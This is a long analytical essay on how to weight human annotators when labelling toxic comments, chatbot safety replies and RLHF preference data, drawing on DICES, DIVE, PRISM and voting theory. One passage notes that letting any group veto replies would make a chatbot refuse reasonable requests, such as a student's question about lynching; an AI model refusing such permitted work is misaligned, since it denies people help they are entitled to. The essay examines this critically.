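Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group usually have the most relevant experience of the harms it faces. A similar idea in philosophy, standpoint theory, holds that people's social position affects what they can know. Sandra Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalised people, because those lives raise questions that people in more comfortable positions tend not to ask. Someone who has received the same coded insult many times may recognise it in a comment that looks innocent to others.

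Standpoint theory allows that the people targeted can be wrong. Alison Wylie, who defends a version of it, rejects the idea that members of oppressed groups automatically know more because of their position. She argues that their advantage depends on the topic and comes from reflecting on their experience, so some members may lack it, and outsiders who have studied the topic may acquire some of it.

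If the targets should count for more because they know more, their extra weight should depend on how much more they know. Suppose people are judging whether a phrase is a coded insult, targets are right 80% of the time, others are right 60% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. Under the kind of reliability weighting that Dawid and Skene's model uses, each target's vote should count log(0.8 / 0.2) / log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 3.4 times as much as another person's. If both groups are right 60% of the time, the targets should get no extra weight. Measuring the real accuracy rates would require independent evidence of what the phrase meant, such as the commenter's other posts.

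The main objection is that members of a group disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the insulted group have adopted to express solidarity or pride. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to label 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. The annotators agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the anti-Black slur, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.21 for the sexist one. Telling them to assume that the post's author belonged to the group barely increased agreement. Alpha for whether to report the post was 0.18 under that assumption, compared with 0.15 for an outside author.

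The study had only 21 annotators and used posts that are unusually hard to interpret. All the annotators came from the communities, so the study can't show whether outsiders would have judged the posts better or worse. Disagreement among community members doesn't by itself mean that outsiders' judgments should count equally, just as disagreement among physicians doesn't mean a hospital should give everyone an equal vote on diagnoses. It does undermine the practice of treating one or two members' answers as the view of the whole group. If a post doesn't reveal who wrote it or for whom, giving anyone's guess more weight won't supply that information.

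A second objection is that demographics predict individual labels poorly, so group membership is an unreliable sign of knowledge. This is a good reason to test for that knowledge directly, for example by asking annotators what a phrase means before they label posts containing it. But the objection applies less if "toxic" means "likely to make someone leave the discussion", the definition that Goyal and colleagues use. The targets' reactions then help determine the correct label, whether or not the targets know more than anyone else.

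### What targets and authors have to lose

Fleisig and colleagues also argue that the people targeted should count for more because they would suffer most of the harm. A hateful comment may frighten them or drive them off a platform, while other readers can scroll past it. Similarly, someone who lives beside a proposed runway has a stronger claim to be heard about it than someone 50 miles away, even if both understand the plans equally well.

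But the people whose posts a platform removes also have something to lose, and they may belong to the targeted group themselves. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators' decisions with scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. For two of the three slurs, the scores better matched what annotators would report if the author were an outsider. A platform that relied on those scores could remove a gay man's joke to his friends because the same words would be hateful from an outsider. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble with comments that set two groups against each other, for example by accusing one of attacking the other.

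The obvious reply is that a platform should consider authors' interests too, rather than ignore everyone's. But even then, caring more about a question doesn't make a person more likely to answer it correctly, and courts keep victims off juries partly for that reason. If a label is meant to record whether a phrase is a coded threat, having more at stake is no reason to give someone a larger vote on it. Having more at stake is a better reason to give them more say in the platform's policy, such as how sure moderators must be before they remove a possible threat.

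The argument from stakes also doesn't establish how much more the targets' judgments should count. Suppose 7 of 10 annotators from the targeted group call a comment toxic, as do 36 of the 90 other annotators.

| Weighting | Weight of each target's vote | Weighted share for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Every person counts equally | 1 | 43% |
| Targets are more accurate, as in the example above | 3.4 | 48% |
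| Targets as a group have half the influence | 9 | 55% |

The comment is labelled toxic only when each target's vote counts more than 4.5 times as much as another person's. Someone who accepts the argument from knowledge, with the accuracies assumed above, would leave the comment up, but someone who thinks the targets' stake entitles them to half the influence would take it down.

### When others discount their word

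In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker called it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her main examples is the jury in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird* that disbelieves Tom Robinson, an innocent Black man, because of his race. A moderator who dismisses a report of racism because "those people are always offended" makes the same mistake.

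On its own, the concern about testimonial injustice supports giving targets the credibility they would have had without prejudice, but not extra weight. Majority vote already counts everyone's label once. People can lose a vote without anyone doubting their honesty or competence, so losing is not a testimonial injustice.

The argument is stronger against methods that do discount people, such as the Dawid-Skene model, which can treat informed dissent as error. If a few Jewish annotators regularly recognise an antisemitic code that the others miss, the model may give less weight to their labels on all other comments. The effect is similar to what Fricker describes, but it doesn't quite fit her definition because the cause is a statistical assumption, not a listener's prejudice. Developers can check for it by comparing different groups' reliability scores and reading the comments on which a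 low-scoring group disagreed with the others.

Extra weight given as compensation for past disbelief would often go to annotators who had not themselves been disbelieved, and it could lead a platform to accept mistaken labels. Recruiting more members of the targeted group would respond to that history more directly, because the platform would hear from them without assuming that each is more credible than anyone else.

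### Who does the work and who picks the jury

Giving targets more say usually means asking them to read more abuse. Chance and colleagues received 54 responses to their first survey, but only 21 people finished the labelling task, for which they received a $45 gift card. Some withdrew and others didn't reply, but the researchers don't report how many found the material upsetting. Annotators may also have to disclose that they belong to the targeted group, which Fleisig and colleagues note may be unsafe in countries where that group faces persecution.

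Predicting people's ratings could spare them some of this work, but it could also replace a group's opinions with a stereotype, a risk that Occhipinti and colleagues found. As a compromise, Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predictions to find comments on which a targeted group may disagree with the majority, then asking members of that group or sending the comments to a human moderator. They also found that annotators' race, social media use and views on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted individual ratings as well as a full set of demographics did, so a project could collect less private information. Neither measure removes the burden, so it seems fair to pay people well and let them choose which kinds of abuse they read.

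Whoever fills the 12 seats also has a lot of power, since two seats were enough to reverse the verdict in the example. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a platform could blame an unpopular decision on its "jury". They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting anyone try out other juries.

They can also point out that every dataset already has some mix of annotators. The jury that was 74% White resulted from who happened to sign up for the work, and users had no way of finding out its composition. An explicit choice of jurors is easier to criticise. But publishing the composition doesn't give users the power to change it, so a platform that wants to share control would need to let the affected communities help choose the jurors. Automating the choice, as Fleisig and colleagues do, transfers much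 of the power to whoever decides which groups the system can recognise.

### Leaving out prejudiced annotators

A platform might also give some annotators less say, or none. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a variety common among Black Americans. Participants also completed questionnaires, including one based on the Modern Racism Scale, which measures resentment of racial minorities and denial of racial inequality.

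People with higher scores on this scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation between people's ratings. High scorers also rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Race made less difference than attitudes. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, compared with 3.59 for White participants, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. A developer who chooses raters by race is therefore selecting for these attitudes only very roughly.

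A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found weaker associations in the same direction. For the anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people who scored high on the scale and at 0.17 with ratings from people who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and Sap and colleagues call this part of their work a pilot.

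Excluding prejudiced annotators can easily become circular. A developer might decide that a post is racist and remove everyone who disagrees, on the grounds that they must be prejudiced. Agreement among the remaining annotators is then no evidence that the label is correct, because the developer kept only those who shared the developer's own opinion.

Sap and colleagues' method avoids this form of circularity because they measured attitudes with questions that didn't mention the posts, so the scores could have turned out to be unrelated to the ratings. But a correlation doesn't show whether high or low scorers judge the posts correctly. To justify excluding high scorers, a developer must also argue that resentment of a group makes people worse at recognising hostility towards it. That is very plausible, just as a juror who despises the defendant is likely to weigh the evidence badly, whatever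 the right verdict is. The argument is weaker for annotators in the middle of the scale. Conservatives also tend to score higher on such scales, so a strict cut-off could exclude people for their politics.

Adjusting for how severe each annotator is in general doesn't solve the problem. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes how the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a large public dataset, estimates the severity of each comment and the leniency of each rater together. In simplified form, such a model assumes that

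log-odds of a harsher answer = hatefulness of the comment − leniency of the rater − difficulty of the question.

Difficulty here means how hateful a comment has to be before people give the harsher answer. The model can correct for someone who is lenient about everything. But someone who is harsh about insults to White people and lenient about insults to Black people may have average leniency overall, so the model would not correct for them.

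A developer could test for this kind of bias by showing annotators the same sentence about different groups, such as "They should all go back where they came from", and looking for those who call it hateful only when it targets certain groups. The test compares each annotator's answers with one another, so it doesn't assume that either label is correct. But the same words can be a threat to one group and an empty insult to another with a different history, so an annotator may have a good reason to label them differently. The developer would need to ask for annotators' reasons and judge them, which might still require help from people who know the history.

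The decision also depends on what the label is for. A researcher who wants to know how Americans react to anti-Black posts needs the ratings of prejudiced Americans, and excluding them would make the result inaccurate. If the label is meant to predict whether Black readers would leave a forum, a White annotator's own reaction is irrelevant, whether or not the annotator is prejudiced. A developer only has to argue that prejudice makes someone a bad judge if annotators are supposed to judge whether a post is racist.

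## Safety ratings of chatbots: what it means to weight every rater equally

Equal weighting can mean giving the same influence to every rater, every group of raters or every user of a product, and these rules can produce different verdicts on the same item. Yet people rarely justify equal weighting, while departures from it, such as giving extra weight to the people a comment targets or none to prejudiced annotators, seem to need a justification. Safety ratings of chatbots are a good test case because researchers have collected them from unusually large and varied groups of people.

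### The DICES conversations

Much of the evidence comes from DICES, the pair of datasets on which Kohli ran the Dawid-Skene model. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) drew two samples from 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each sampled conversation.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
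| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173, in the United States and India | 123, all in the United States |
| Division of work | Each rater judged some of the conversations | Every rater judged every conversation |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |

For the smaller dataset, the team wanted ten raters in each of 12 groups, one for each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. They removed raters who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 were fairly balanced by race, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people, but nearly half belonged to the youngest age group. Removing a rater amounts to giving that person a weight of zero, and the removals affected the groups unevenly. For example, the team removed six Black raters but no Latino ones.

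The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure, and a single yes made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Under this rule, a rater who objects to a reply on any ground counts as calling it unsafe. If one of three raters objects to a reply as biased, another as misinformation and the third as an advertisement, the vote to call it unsafe is unanimous, although each objection would lose a separate vote by two to one. An endorsement of a celebrity also counts as being as unsafe as incitement to violence.

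In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority label on 34% of them. For 30% of the conversations, the experts considered them unsafe and the majority considered them safe. The reverse was true for 4%.

### Where the groups differed

In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. If the pool had been 80% White and 20% Black, with the same rates in each group, about 43% would have called it unsafe.

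Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across the whole of DICES, they found no clear difference between most racial groups once they held other characteristics constant. Some combinations of race and gender did differ. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. But some groups were tiny, with only ten Indigenous raters, and adding the combinations hardly improved the fit of the statistical model. The paper also includes contradictory statements about whether older or younger raters found more replies unsafe, so its result for age can't be used without re-examining the data.

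Other analyses also suggest that demographic groups explain only a little of the disagreement. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports low agreement among DICES-350 raters (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24), but finds that demographics only weakly predict their ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that most DICES conversations did not polarise raters, whereas many comments in two datasets of toxicity and hate speech did.

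Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for reasons behind the ratings. They described each DICES-350 conversation by simple features, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". They then found short rules, of the form "unsafe if this feature and that one are both present", that reproduced each rater's labels. When they compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels, they found three patterns.

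- Some raters called a harmless reply unsafe when the user had written something harmful. The instructions were to judge only the reply.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected to follow-up questions that invited the user to say more about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues count the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as gaps in the policy. That is plausible, but labels alone can't establish it, because a rater could understand the instructions and still think a friendly answer to abuse is unsafe.

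Rules fitted to the majority label within each demographic group differed between groups. Millennials, but not older raters, objected when a chatbot responded warmly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject. Raters with a college degree objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, but those with less education did not. With only 350 conversations and many possible rules, some of these differences may be due to chance.

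### Image safety and cultural differences

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this work to images. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 model-generated images, each with its prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of nearly equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each image received at least 20 ratings, and some received 30 or more. Raters used a five-point scale to score how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

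If a Black and a White rater judged the same image, the Black rater had a 0.57 chance of giving the higher score for personal harm, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged the harm to others, the first two figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52. People apparently differed less about what others would find harmful than about what they found harmful themselves.

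Small average differences between groups can still change whether some images are flagged. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then looked for images that only the group would usually flag. Among 450 images that raised questions of bias, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other raters would have passed, or about 5% to 6%. The researchers chose the images because they had divided specialist raters, so the figure for ordinary images is probably lower.

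*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) compares raters by country. It sorts countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. It counts an item as culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe.

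1. If *k* of a group's *n* raters call the item unsafe, treat the group's true rate θ as uncertain, with the distribution Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).
2. Calculate *H*, the probability that θ is above one half.
3. Multiply the group's *H* by (1 − *H*) for every other group. The item is culturally sensitive if the result is above 0.5 for exactly one group.

For example, all five raters from one group called an angry comment about the Catholic Church harmful, and none of the eight from another did. With just those two groups, the result is (1 − 0.5⁶) × (1 − 0.5⁹), or about 0.98.

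By this measure, 13.1% of the conversations in DICES-990 and 13.9% of the images in DIVE are culturally sensitive. Of the 130 such conversations in DICES-990, 107 were judged unsafe only by the Indian raters, the group with more traditional and survival-oriented values, so a pool of only Americans would have judged them safe.

The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, however. Saakyan and colleagues accept groups with as few as three raters, so an item can qualify if two of three people in one group object and none of three in another do. If everyone in both groups had the same 30% chance of objecting, about 17% of items with three raters from each group would still qualify by chance. Chance matters less in DICES-990, where conversations have dozens of ratings, but across the datasets, raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the rate of qualifying items from roughly 10% to 3%. Describing these items as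 unsafe content that a narrower pool would miss also assumes that one group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe, which is a choice about how to weight raters.

### Equal raters, equal groups, equal users

Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's reply. The reply is called unsafe by 20% of the 70 raters in group A, 60% of the 20 in group B, and 90% of the 10 in group C. That makes 14, 12 and 9 "unsafe" votes.

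| Rule | Calculation | Share for "unsafe" | Verdict with a majority cut-off | Verdict with a 30% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater counts equally | (14 + 12 + 9) / 100 | 35% | Cleared | Flagged |
| Every group counts equally | (20% + 60% + 90%) / 3 | 57% | Flagged | Flagged |
| Each rater in C counts three times | (14 + 12 + 27) / 120 | 44% | Cleared | Flagged |

The first two rules are both "equal", but they give opposite results when the cut-off is a majority. Under the second rule, one person in group C has as much influence as seven in group A. The result depends on the cut-off as well as the weights. All three rules flag the reply if the cut-off is below 35%, and none does if it is above 57%.

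The result of counting groups equally also depends on how the groups are defined. If the developer splits A into two groups of 35 whose members answer in the same way, the share for "unsafe" drops from 57% to 47.5% and the reply passes a majority cut-off, even though no rater has changed their answer. Researchers have defined groups differently. Aroyo and colleagues recruited Asian raters for DICES-350 as one of four groups, while Rastogi and colleagues recruited East Asian and South Asian raters as two of five.

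Both teams then had pools in which counting each rater equally came close to counting each group equally. Most of the weighting in a plain average of the DIVE ratings happened during recruitment, so a developer who takes that average may not realise the ratings are weighted.

Developers might care more about users than raters. If half of a chatbot's users resemble group A, 30% resemble B and 20% resemble C, then with every *user* weighted equally, the share for "unsafe" is 0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 46%. The rater pool contains too many people from A, so the developer has to weight raters unequally to get this result. Pollsters make the same correction when a survey reaches too many older people.

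Some methods first reduce each group to a single verdict, as NUTMEG does by estimating one true label per group. In the example, A would clear the reply, and B and C would flag it. The result is two to one for "unsafe" if groups count equally, and 70 to 30 for "safe" if they count by size. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) studied a similar problem. They asked how to weight the votes of delegates from constituencies of different sizes so that every individual has the same influence. If people's preferences are independent and follow the same distribution in every constituency, a delegate's weight should be proportional to the square root of the constituency's size. That would give A a weight of 8.4 against 7.6 for B and C together, so the reply would narrowly pass. But as opinion divides along constituency lines, as it does in the example, the weights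 should quickly become proportional to size.

A stricter approach lets any group block an item. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a system catches whatever any group considers harmful. Omar and colleagues apply a similar standard to automated judges. Four language models passed their test against the whole DICES-350 rater pool, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters. By one measure in DICES, Latino raters agreed with one another more than raters in other racial groups did, so a model that differed from them may have stood out more.

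Giving every group a veto protects small groups from harmful responses that most raters consider safe, but it also makes the chatbot more likely to refuse reasonable requests. A chatbot that avoids every subject some group objects to might refuse to discuss lynching, even with a Black student who is writing about it.

### Political equality and May's theorem

The most familiar argument for equal votes is that people are moral equals. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based democracy on the judgement that all human beings have equal intrinsic worth.

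The argument from political equality applies to people who have to live with a decision. Citizens vote on laws that bind them, but most raters are strangers to the people who will use the chatbot. A company that gives 104 contractors one vote each treats the contractors equally but gives millions of users no vote. Political equality would justify equal votes among raters if they were a random sample of everyone affected. When they aren't, it supports adjusting the raters' weights so that the people affected count equally.

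Another argument comes from Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions.

- **Decisiveness.** Every combination of votes produces a result, even if the result is a tie.
- **Anonymity.** If two people exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If everyone reverses their vote, the result reverses.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If there is a tie and one person switches to an option, that option wins.

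The theorem holds for any group of voters, including raters, and raters who answer "unsure" can count as abstaining. But the claim that a safety test should meet the theorem's conditions needs a defence. One condition, anonymity, rules out giving extra weight to group C's ratings, which is reasonable only if it doesn't matter who objects. Someone who thinks a targeted group has special knowledge would reject anonymity.

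Neutrality is even harder to defend here because it treats "safe" and "unsafe" as interchangeable, and passing a dangerous reply may be much worse than blocking a harmless one. A 30% cut-off violates neutrality. It flags the reply in the example, which has 35 votes for "unsafe", and would still flag it if everyone reversed their vote and the count rose to 65. A developer who prefers this lower cut-off therefore can't use May's theorem to defend the voting rule, although the rule can still count every rater equally.

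May's theorem also concerns a single choice between two options, but each rater's verdict in DICES-350 combines 16 answers. The theorem's conditions don't determine whether to vote on each question first or on the overall verdicts. With the three raters who each had a different objection, voting on each question first clears the reply because each objection gets only one vote, while voting on the overall verdicts flags it unanimously.

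### Condorcet's jury theorem

May's theorem doesn't depend on anyone being right. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, defends majority vote as a way of finding the truth. If *n* people vote, *n* is odd, and each has an independent probability *p* of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

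where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. This is the calculation behind the earlier example of moral judgements, where a majority of 101 people was right about 98% of the time with *p* at 60%, and about 2% of the time with *p* at 40%. As the group grows, the probability approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that voters' errors are independent. Safety ratings may meet none of these conditions. Under the policy, there is usually a correct answer to whether a reply promotes a brand, but there may be none to whether a joke about religion is harmful. If there is none, *p*, the probability that a rater is right, is undefined.

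The expert labels in DICES allow a rough check of whether the raters erred independently and were usually right. If the labels were correct and each of the 104 raters independently matched them 60% of the time, the majority would have matched them on about 98% of conversations. It matched them on 66%. So either the expert labels were unreliable, or the raters shared errors or had low accuracy on many conversations. The experts alone considered far more conversations unsafe than the majority alone did, which suggests that the two groups applied different standards.

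Even weakly correlated errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, 101 raters provide about as much information as 9 independent ones, because 101 / (1 + 100 × 0.1) ≈ 9. A majority of 9 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time is right only about 73% of the time. Raters who misread the instructions in the same way, as some in DICES apparently did, would have correlated errors.

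### What the client wants to hear

Paid work may also lead raters to make the same errors. *The Consensus Trap*, the review that warned against "manufactured consensus", covers 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. It describes "performative alignment", in which workers who fear losing their pay suppress their own views and try to guess what the client wants. This pressure is especially strong in the Global South, where many annotators have little economic security, according to the review.

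If raters report what they think the client's opinion is instead of their own, that undermines two of the arguments for equal votes. Such a vote doesn't give the rater a say, so counting it equally does little for political equality. And if 100 raters all make the same guess about the client, their errors aren't independent, so adding raters makes the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

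The review doesn't measure how often raters do this, and part of its discussion relies on comparisons with other insecure work, such as ride-hail driving. The DICES raters were contractors on a standard wage. But Homan and colleagues report that they treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign that a rater was unreliable. They inspected each case before removing anyone, which makes this less worrying. Still, raters who know that clients check for disagreement have a reason to give the answer they expect others to give.

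Raters applying a company's policy have to work out what the policy means, so some attention to what the client wants is part of the job, but it spoils the data when the aim is to record people's own opinions. DICES has elements of both, because its questions describe policy categories, while the researchers treat differences in the answers as differences in perspective. Paying raters regardless of their answers, and telling them so, would reduce the pressure to give the answers the client wants. A team could test for that pressure by telling some raters, chosen at random, that the client expects most replies to be safe, then comparing their ratings with those of the others.

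### Weighting by competence or by stake

If some raters judge better than others, a developer could give them more weight, as the Dawid-Skene model does, but it is hard to find out who they are. The obvious standard in DICES is the expert label. However, the experts flagged many more replies than the crowd did, so weighting raters by how often they match the experts would tend to favour those who flag a lot. Such weighting makes sense for questions about promoting brands, because the experts help to write the guidelines and so have authority over what the guidelines mean. It makes less sense for the reply about the lynching tree, if the aim is to find out how that reply would affect readers.

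Weighting raters by competence also faces a moral objection. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing better than others doesn't by itself entitle anyone to rule them. A doctor may know which diet is best for a patient, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to impose it. The objection is weak when raters are judging a fact, such as whether a reply contains a false claim, because a more accurate label doesn't give anyone power over others. It is stronger when the label determines what a chatbot will discuss with adults who disagree about the risks.

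Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this view, equal votes suit only decisions where stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. Stakes in a chatbot's reply are often unequal. A reply that insults one religion affects its members more than other people, and someone who never uses the chatbot may have no stake at all.

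In the worked example, the rule that counts each person in C three times would follow from this principle if members of C had three times as much at stake. The rule wouldn't change the majority verdict. Changing it would require each vote from C to count at least 4.75 times as much as any other, because (26 + 9*w*) / (90 + 10*w*) reaches one half when *w* = 4.75.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey add that feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself entitle someone to extra power. If DIVE's question about personal harm were used to measure stakes, giving more weight to people who report more harm would reward strong feelings. It would also count the same answer twice, once as a vote for "unsafe" and again as a reason to increase the weight of that vote. A better measure would use evidence about what happens to people, such as whether members of a group stop using a service after certain kinds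 of replies.

Raters' own stakes are usually irrelevant. A contractor reads a reply once, for money, and may never use the chatbot. If the contractor's vote deserves extra weight, it is because the contractor represents users who have a lot at stake, and this justification holds only if the contractor would judge replies as those users would. Philosophers also disagree about how people's stakes should affect their voting power. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes faces serious objections, and defend a criterion based on personal autonomy instead.

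### Fair terms without agreement

These arguments are all attempts to find the correct weights, but people who disagree about a reply may also disagree about the weights. John Rawls's idea of public justification, developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is meant to avoid this impasse. Rawls thought that free people who reason carefully will continue to disagree about religion and morality, but that they can still live under common rules if they could all reasonably accept the reasons for those rules. For example, a Catholic and an atheist can both support freedom of worship without agreeing about God.

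For safety ratings, this means people need to accept the procedure, but not necessarily every label. Members of group C might accept losing some votes under a rule they consider fair. They have less reason to accept a simple majority if they lose nearly every time, which could easily happen when A makes up 70% of the pool. Members of A could reasonably object to a rule that lets ten people decide what the chatbot may discuss with everyone.

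Both sides might accept a compromise. A strong objection from any group could send the reply to a second panel, which would hear each side's reasons and decide by a rule the company had published in advance. The company could also set a lower cut-off for replies that might lead to violence than for jokes. Neither side would get the rule it likes best, but each could see why someone in the other's position might insist on some protection.

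One weakness of public justification is that several rules could pass the test, and someone still has to choose one. Another is that the test covers only reasonable objections, and people can disagree about which objections are reasonable. A company that decides this alone could dismiss objections from any group it finds inconvenient. Publishing its reasons would help people criticise the rule, but its users might not be able to accept reasons that the company finds convincing. The company would have to ask them, and be willing to change the rule in response.

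People don't always need a common rule. An adult who enjoys jokes about religion and one who hates them could choose different settings on the same chatbot. But settings can't resolve a dispute about whether a reply would help someone hurt a third person, who has no control over either user's settings.

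## Preference data for language models: whose choices set their behaviour

A chatbot can often give several safe answers to the same message. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). To teach a model which kind of answer to give, developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. These choices are labels too, and they affect the tone, length and opinions of the answers everyone receives.

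### From choices to behaviour

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. The developer first trains a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a numerical score *r*(*y*). It usually assumes the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(a person prefers *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))).

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point more should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

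The developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores, while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this stage:

new probability of *y* ∝ original probability of *y* × e^(β*r*(*y*)),

where β controls how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.3 points more. If β is 1, it becomes 1.35 times as likely as the other. If β is 10, it becomes 20 times as likely, so a narrow lead can almost eliminate the runner-up.

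The formula has no term for who made each choice. It treats disagreement as random variation around a shared score, which is reasonable only if the same standard of correctness applies to all the choices. A preference label could be correct in at least four senses.

- It reports what the annotator prefers. Only a slip, carelessness or a lie would then make it wrong.
- It reports what the annotator would prefer with more information. Someone who picks a confident answer without noticing its invented citation gives the wrong label in this sense.
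- It follows the developer's instructions, such as to choose the more helpful answer. An annotator who picks the funnier one has then made a mistake, even if they do prefer it.
- It matches what a wider population prefers. An honest and well-informed annotator can easily be wrong about that.

### Widening the pool

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with feedback from about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, selected them partly by how well they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers on a labelling task. Keeping the team small made communication easier. Most of the contractors were English speakers, and selecting for agreement favoured people who shared the researchers' judgement. The researchers acknowledged that the contractors' beliefs and backgrounds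 might have affected the labels.

Later projects asked many more people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from around the world for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models.

| Project | People | Where | What they did | What came of it |
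|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models | A public dataset, later used to train research models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Chose among four answers at a time, giving 233,319 comparisons | A public dataset |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 | Living in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts | Some changes to the Model Spec, and a public dataset |

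PRISM's participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked them to discuss their values in some conversations and something controversial in others. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

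Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone. Groups of 10 Americans were more likely to make a poor choice than groups of 100. The models chosen by groups of 100 White Americans suited the whole population, on average, at least as well as those chosen by representative groups, but they suited non-White Americans less well.

When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, it was their favourite only 45% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. But the figure is probably low partly because individual participants were inconsistent. A follow-up, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had 530 of the participants both rate and rank four conversations. Their highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time.

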